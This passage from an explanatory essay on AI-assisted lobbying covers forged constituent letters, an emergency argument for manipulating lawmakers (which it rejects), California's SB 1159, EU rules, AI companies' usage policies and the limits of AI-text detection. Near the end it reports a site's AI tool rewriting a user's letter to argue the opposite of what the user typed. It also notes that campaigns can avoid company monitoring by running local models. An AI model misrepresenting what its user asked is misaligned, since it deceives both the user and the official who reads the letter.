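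Polls have gaps too, since they cover only the questions that someone thought to ask. A survey could show that 62% of an Ohio district supports AI testing without revealing that small clinics can't afford the paperwork, which the woman in Ohio explained in her letter. Polls also usually give the same weight to someone who will lose a business and someone who formed an opinion on the spot. Gutmann and Thompson want citizens to exchange reasons, so by their standard a percentage is a poor replacement for a letter that explains its writer's view.

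AI may be able to find those reasons in a large pile of mail. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI could shore up democracy*, argue that advocacy groups currently have an incentive to submit as many comments as possible to get noticed. Software that summarised the common points and passed on the unusual ones would weaken that incentive, because extra copies of a letter would add nothing. Anno Takahiro, a candidate for governor of Tokyo in 2024, used an AI avatar to answer 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream and revised his policy platform using hundreds of comments, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement*. He came fifth out of 56 candidates and later won a seat in the national parliament.

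This is a promising way to handle the volume of messages, but while software can flag letters that make unusual points, it can't replace the effort of writing as a signal of how much the sender cares. Officials could also use AI to send polite replies to messages they intend to ignore, and citizens would have trouble telling these from sincere replies.

The noise argument doesn't show that the woman in Ohio should write her letter by hand. Her one message adds almost no noise, and if she stays silent while campaigns send thousands, her representative will hear from them instead. The responsibility belongs mainly to organisations that send messages in bulk, and to legislatures that could build better ways of listening. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) describes a similar problem with laws that citizens propose and put to a public vote. AI makes these proposals easier to produce and more frequent,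 while weakening the debate that gives the results their legitimacy.

### The emergency argument

People who think AI could kill everyone might see these concerns as a luxury. Their argument for breaking the rules would go like this:

1. Advanced AI threatens a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.
2. Strict safety rules would make that catastrophe much less likely.
3. Lawmakers will pass the rules in time if campaigners manipulate them, but not otherwise.
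4. Preventing a catastrophe justifies lesser wrongs, including manipulation.
5. Campaigners are therefore justified in manipulating lawmakers to get the rules passed.

This argument deserves a serious answer because nearly everyone accepts some version of the fourth premise. It is fine to break a stranger's window to rescue a child from a fire, and most people would lie to a murderer about where a victim was hiding. A few forged letters also seem trivial next to the possible benefit. A law that lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save, on average, 8 million of the roughly 8 billion people now alive.

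But the first three premises are all uncertain. An advocate who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51% sure that all three are true. That alone doesn't defeat the argument, since half of 8 million lives is still an enormous number. The greater danger is that a mistaken law could do harm, for example by stopping careful developers while careless ones continue elsewhere. Honest debate gives other people a chance to notice the mistake. Campaigners need to hear objections like Lord Tarassenko's, that a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable, and they are less likely to hear them if they have misled the people who could raise them.

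If high stakes justify deception by safety campaigners, they also justify it by their opponents. An AI executive might sincerely believe that strict rules would delay cures for diseases that kill millions of people each year, or let a hostile government develop the most powerful systems first. Even if only the side that is actually right is justified in deceiving, both sides think they are right, so both would deceive. Lawmakers would then have little reason to believe anyone who warned them about AI, and the side with more money would probably be better at deceiving them.

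On Christiano's account, this is more than a tactical problem. People who disagree about justice can still treat one another as equals by giving everyone a say. A campaigner who deceives a legislature because the public seems too slow to see the danger has decided that one group's judgement should count for more than everyone else's. The campaigner may know more about AI than most voters, which is a good reason for voters to listen but doesn't entitle the campaigner to decide for them.

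Laws won by deceit are also fragile. Gutmann and Thompson discuss the 2003 Iraq war, which the US government justified partly by the threat of weapons of mass destruction. They write that when a main reason for a decision turns out to be false, it casts doubt on the justification, and that if the reason was deceptive, it also casts doubt on the government's respect for its citizens. Critics couldn't undo the invasion, but a legislature can repeal a safety law. AI rules would have to survive changes of government, and they would need cooperation from companies and probably support from other countries. A scandal about how they passed would give opponents a strong reason to reopen the debate. Durability matters less if the danger will peak within months, because a law that lasts a year might then be enough.

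The best reply is that emergencies sometimes excuse ordinary wrongs, even if people can abuse the excuse. We let a rescuer break a window to save someone from a fire, although burglars might also claim to be rescuing someone. But the rescuer can see the fire, has no time to ask permission, and can explain everything to the owner afterwards. An engineer who lied to a guard to shut down an AI system that was about to cause a disaster might be in a similar position.

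A campaign for legislation, by contrast, lasts for months or years and can use honest methods, such as ControlAI's briefings. Honest campaigning may still fail, and ControlAI has not secured the ban it wants. But the third premise also requires that manipulation would succeed, and the known cases of disowned emails give little reason to think it would.

Gutmann and Thompson allow governments some secrecy if officials have good reasons for it and people can challenge the evidence later. This limited exception is for officials who have to answer for what they did, whereas people who forge letters for a campaign hope nobody finds out. Civil disobedience is a better model for people who believe that ordinary politics is failing. Christiano notes that protesters who openly break a law and accept the punishment can show good faith and a general loyalty to the law. A safety campaigner who blocks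 the entrance to a data centre leaves lawmakers free to judge the cause.

Even if an emergency excused the campaigner, it wouldn't make the resulting law legitimate. The people who lost a vote because of forged letters would still have good reason to say that the process was unfair to them.

### Conditions for legitimate use

Despite their differences, these views support several of the same conditions for AI-assisted advocacy.

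Each letter should come from **a real person who has approved it**, or at least approved its position on the bill. Inventing senders is illegitimate on all three views because it gives one person the influence of many, puts insincere claims into the debate, and misinforms lawmakers about their districts.

Someone should check the facts in a message before it goes out. If an organiser supplies the text, the organiser should be responsible for checking it. Citizens can't verify every claim a chatbot makes about a bill, but they can leave out the ones that seem doubtful.

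A lawmaker should be able to find out who organised and paid for a campaign, even when a contractor ran it. Sanders and Schneier want organisations to take more responsibility for avoiding the "unknowing" use of AI-assisted impersonation on their behalf. In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2023) also warn about "microlegislation", small changes to a legal text that serve a narrow interest. They think AI could make it much harder to tell whom a change benefits, so an advocate who offers an amendment should also say who would gain from it.

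Beyond these conditions, people can reasonably disagree about what to require. Labelling AI-written text could lead staff to discount people who needed help with English. Limiting how many messages an organiser can send would reduce noise, but it would also restrict a charity whose supporters all sincerely want to write. It is also unclear how closely people have to supervise software that writes for them. They clearly do enough if they approve each letter, and too little if they never see any, but someone might reasonably give an AI agent a standing instruction to oppose every bill that cuts funding for their child's school.

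The hardest disagreement is about the company that asks millions of customers to oppose the testing bill. Its customers are real, its claims are accurate and everyone knows who is behind the campaign. On the representation view, Congress has learned something true about those customers, as long as it doesn't mistake them for the whole country. Habermas could accept the campaign if the charity has a fair chance to answer it in public. Christiano's principle is harder to satisfy, because the company's reach comes from its business and ordinary citizens have no comparable reach. Meeting that objection would mean changing how much influence comes from money and size, with or without AI.

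## What laws and AI companies' terms allow

In the United States, a company has a constitutional right to ask millions of customers to write to Congress about an AI testing bill, and federal law often doesn't require it to report the campaign. The law is stricter about forged letters, but how strict depends on who receives them and, in California from January 2027, on whether the forger used AI.

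### The right to petition

The First Amendment protects free speech and the right to petition the government, and people don't have to write their own messages to exercise either right. Courts would probably strike down a law that stopped the woman in Ohio from using a chatbot for her letter.

The First Amendment also protects anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. But the right to speak to officials doesn't oblige them to listen, so a House office can ask for a name and address before it counts a letter.

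In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring paid lobbyists to disclose their clients and spending. The Court said Congress could seek information about pressure exerted through an "artificially stimulated letter campaign". This suggests that a disclosure rule for grassroots campaigns could survive today, but that isn't certain because the Court has since become more protective of donors' privacy.

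### The federal gap for grassroots lobbying

The main federal law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (text on govinfo), defines a lobbying contact as a spoken or written communication to a covered official on behalf of a client. Research and planning for such contacts also count as lobbying. An organisation that does only grassroots lobbying, which means getting citizens to contact officials, does not have to register, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

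If a company pays a contractor $500,000 to get 50,000 people to email Congress, and neither of them contacts a lawmaker directly, neither has to register. If the company also has registered lobbyists, whether it must report the $500,000 depends on which definition of lobbying it uses. Organisations that choose to report under the tax code's definition must include grassroots spending, according to a law firm's guide, *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns*.

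AI could open a second gap by reducing the time paid advocates spend on lobbying. According to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, a paid advocate counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one contact and spend at least 20% of their time for a client on lobbying over three months. For a full-time employee, that is about 104 of 520 hours. The definition measures a person's time, so work done by software presumably doesn't count. If AI cuts the employee's research and drafting from 120 hours to 30, they could write to just as many offices and no longer count as a lobbyist.

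Enforcement is slow even where the law applies. GAO reports that from 2015 to 2024, federal prosecutors in Washington received 3,566 referrals for missing quarterly reports, and about 63% were still pending at the end of 2024. Congress also doesn't seem eager to widen the law. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) put federal lobbying revenue at more than $5 billion in the first year of Trump's second term. That figure largely excludes paid grassroots mobilisation.

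Some states go further. Hawaii counts asking people to contact their legislators as lobbying, according to the Hawaii State Ethics Commission's *Lobbyist Registration & Expenditure Reporting* (2026). California requires groups that do only grassroots lobbying to report certain spending above $5,000, so the $500,000 campaign would probably have to file there if it concerned a state bill.

### Forged names

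Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, the main law against lying to the federal government, applies more narrowly to Congress than to agencies. In the legislative branch, it covers only administrative matters, such as claims for payment, and committee investigations. A campaign that submits forged comments to a federal regulator may therefore be breaking a law that it wouldn't break by sending the same forgeries to a House member about a bill.

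State fraud laws can fill some of the gap. New York's attorney general used existing law against six companies involved in the fake net neutrality comments, which agreed in 2021 and 2023 to pay about $5 million in total. The state didn't need to prove that anyone had used AI.

Since 2011, it has been a crime in California to impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. A prosecutor would have to show that whoever put a resident's name on an email about gas furnaces meant to do one of those things, and that intent isn't obvious. The state updated its civil and criminal false impersonation laws in September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

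Nobody seems to have tested these laws on the disputed emails to California's air districts. In early 2026, California Environmental Voters and other groups asked for an investigation into possible breaches of consumer protection, identity fraud and public participation laws. In March, 22 state and local officials made a similar request in a letter that the Sierra Club sent to Attorney General Rob Bonta and four district attorneys. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one since. Prosecutors often keep investigations quiet, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that the campaigns were legal.

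California Environmental Voters announced a search tool, built from the Southern California district's public records, that lets residents check whether a comment used their name. It could turn up far more cases than the district's own check, which got five replies.

### California's SB 1159

The emails led to a new law, Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1159. It passed both houses with no votes against it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on September 30. It is not yet in force. By California's usual rule, it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

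*SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026) states that an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" under seven laws on public records, open meetings, state rulemaking and environmental review. It bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a human has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own messages, as long as they send no more than an ordinary person might.

If the woman in Ohio lived in California, she could send her edited letter without breaking the law. A campaign that used a language model to write to an air district as 500 invented residents would break the law, but the new ban wouldn't apply if the campaign used a plain template for the same deception. CiviClick denies using AI in Southern California. If that is true, SB 1159 wouldn't have covered its emails.

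The ban also states no penalty, and it doesn't define "governmental agency", so it is unclear whether it covers emails to a state senator. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) says the original bill would also have changed California's Political Reform Act, which regulates lobbying and campaign money. The final version leaves that act out.

*SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the effect of the new definition "not entirely clear" because no agency was treating AI systems as people anyway. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, had warned that an agency could dismiss a real person's comment or records request by declaring that it came from a machine. The committee then added the ban on false representation and the protection for personal use. These amendments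 reduce that risk, but an official still has to decide how much participation is "ordinary".

A case from August 2026 shows how hard the law would be to use. Neighbors for Strong Communities wanted Attorney General Bonta to settle a lawsuit against Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, and its website offered to help people write to him. In *I Typed 'Block the Merger.' AI Revised it to 'Drop Your Opposition.'*, Antell (2026) describes typing a short message thanking Bonta for trying to block the merger. The site's AI turned it into a letter arguing the opposite.

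California's older law on bots wouldn't apply, because it covers only deception meant to sell something or influence an election. SB 1159 could apply to a similar letter next year, but only if the site actually sent the letter and the group knew that it misrepresented its sender. A spokesperson told Antell that the incident "should not have happened", which sounds more like a claim of error than an admission of fraud. Publicity worked faster than any of these laws. Antell (2026) reports in *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* that the tool appeared to be offline within a week of the first article.

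Other states may follow California. In Ohio, some people want a crackdown on the seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, SEJ reported in August.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU regulates some of what American federal law leaves unregulated. Its Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 10, 2025, treats a paid message as political advertising if it is designed to influence an election or "a legislative or regulatory process". In the EU, the $500,000 campaign would have to label its advertisements and say who paid for them. It would need people's explicit consent to use their personal data to target them online, and it couldn't profile them by sensitive traits such as political opinions or religion.

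The regulation lets citizens express their own opinions without a label. It fits private lobbying less well, because its labels and notices are designed for messages that reach the public, not for briefings handed to a lawmaker's aide. It has also made honest campaigning harder. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU rather than comply, so a charity can no longer use ads on two of the biggest platforms to ask people to write to their representatives.

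Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if the distortion causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that hides its purpose while recruiting people to call lawmakers might well count as deceptive, but it would be hard to show that making the call significantly harmed them.

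The act's disclosure rules, which took effect in August 2026, are easier to apply. People must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI system, so the recruiting chatbot couldn't pose as a volunteer, though it wouldn't have to reveal who was paying for it. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. This rule doesn't cover a private letter to a lawmaker, because the letter isn't published, and a campaign's website could avoid the disclosure by having an editor review and take responsibility for each page.

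Providers must also mark AI-generated output in a way that software can detect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to do this. A sender could remove many of these marks by retyping or rewording the text.

### What AI companies prohibit

AI companies' terms can be stricter than the law. The table compares what three companies' published policies imply for three uses. Companies revise these policies often, so the table includes the date of each version. The classifications are interpretations, because the policies set general rules that rarely mention letters to lawmakers.

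| Use | OpenAI (October 2025) | Anthropic (September 2025) | Google (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lobbyist's letter, openly signed | Prohibited as lobbying | Allowed | Allowed |
| Letters from people who never agreed to them | Prohibited as impersonation | Prohibited as deceptive political activity | Prohibited as impersonation |
| Campaign messages tailored to individual voters | Prohibited as campaigning | Prohibited as voter targeting | No specific ban |

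OpenAI has the broadest ban on lobbying, but outside groups already use ChatGPT to draft bills, according to the Politico reporting described earlier. Read literally, the ban might cover a citizen's letter to a senator, though OpenAI presumably doesn't intend that. Anthropic also used to prohibit lobbying, but in 2025 it narrowed the rule to deceptive or disruptive political activity and the targeting of voters. The narrower rule is better because it allows a charity to get help with an honest briefing.

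There is some evidence that AI companies enforce their terms, mostly against election campaigns and fake social media accounts. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended a developer that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a super PAC supporting him. In 2025 Anthropic reported banning a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media personas for its clients. Neither company appears to have announced action against a campaign for the letters it sent to lawmakers.

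That may be because the deception is hard to detect from the requests a chatbot receives. A request for 500 differently worded letters about a gas rule looks the same whether the campaign has 500 willing supporters or a stolen mailing list. A campaign can also avoid the companies' monitoring by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers. The experiments on political opinion suggest that such models can be persuasive enough for this use.

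### Why detecting AI text is a poor test

An office that discounts AI-written letters to guard against forgeries could end up discounting mostly real constituents. Suppose it receives 900 letters from real constituents, half of whom used a chatbot, and 100 from a forger who also used one. A perfect AI detector would flag 550 letters, and 450 of them (82%) would be from real constituents. If the forger had used a template instead, the detector would flag the same 450 real letters and none of the forged ones.

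SB 1159 lets agencies use the detection tools that California's AI Transparency Act requires from large AI developers. The Assembly committee's analysis describes those tools as checking audio, images and video. They might catch a fake face on a video call to a council meeting but wouldn't help with an email.

Mandatory labels have a similar weakness. Forgers would ignore the requirement while honest people complied, so staff who trusted labelled letters less would be penalising constituents for their honesty. Labelling would intrude little on constituents' privacy, but it would also give the office very little information.

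### Naming sponsors and checking senders

Requiring campaigns to name their sponsor puts the burden on organisations instead. If every email had named its sponsor, the Southern California board would have known before the vote who paid for the campaign, which reporters still can't establish. The requirement would disadvantage groups with unpopular views, whose funders may fear harassment. A spending threshold like California's $5,000 would exempt a resident who spends $200 on leaflets but still cover nearly any campaign that hires a contractor.

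Offices also need a way to check that the senders are real, such as the verification codes described earlier, because naming the sponsor doesn't prove this. A test that only proves a person is at the keyboard isn't enough, because that person may not be the one named in the email.

Checking identities intrudes on privacy more than naming a sponsor does. California's law on local meetings lets people comment without giving a name or address, or under an alias, as Oakland Privacy told the Assembly committee. A tenant who complains about a landlord, or an immigrant who fears the authorities, may have good reason to want anonymity. One compromise is for an independent service to tell the office only whether a sender lives in the district. Another is to read every comment for its facts and arguments, but count only verified ones when measuring how many residents are for or against. The second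 is simpler, and it especially suits regulators because an anonymous comment can still contain a good argument.

### Limiting volume

At a hearing recorded by CalMatters, Cabaldon gave the hypothetical example of a city of fewer than 10,000 people receiving 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting. Even at 20,000, more than half the comments would have to come from outsiders, invented people or residents writing more than once. Counting only one comment per verified resident would solve most of the problem without anyone having to judge how the comments were written.

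A cap on how much anyone may send is cruder, because it would stop a machine from flooding a small office but also stop a reporter from sending the same records request to every city in the state. The First Amendment Coalition gives a similar example. California agencies can already ask people to narrow an excessive records request, which is a milder way to deal with volume. Offices could group similar letters instead of limiting how many people send.

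### Asking citizens directly

These remedies still leave offices listening to whoever chooses to write. A random survey avoids that, and forged senders can't get in if the researchers choose whom to contact. With 600 respondents, the margin of error is about four percentage points, whether the district has 60,000 people or 760,000. People can answer without writing a letter or having their representative learn their names. But surveying every district on every bill would be expensive, and people have no opinion on most bills until someone explains them.

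Citizen panels produce better-informed views than surveys do. The organisers choose residents at random, give them evidence from both sides and let them discuss it before they make recommendations. But a panel is too small to measure public opinion precisely, and members have to give up days of their time. Whoever picks the experts also has a lot of influence, so AI companies and safety groups would both want a say in choosing them for a panel on AI rules.

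Software can make such discussions larger and cheaper. *Testimony for the Committee on House Administration's Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation* (Wilson, 2025) describes four online dialogues in 2024 that used an AI-assisted platform to look for agreement among Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel and Palestinians in the occupied territories. Unless organisers recruit participants at random, though, the results, like letters to lawmakers, may not represent the wider public.

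Congress may be slow to adopt tools like this. Wilson's organisation submitted a simple chatbot for House approval in February 2025 and still had no answer that December. Wilson said the wait for new tools is usually a year, half of a House member's term.
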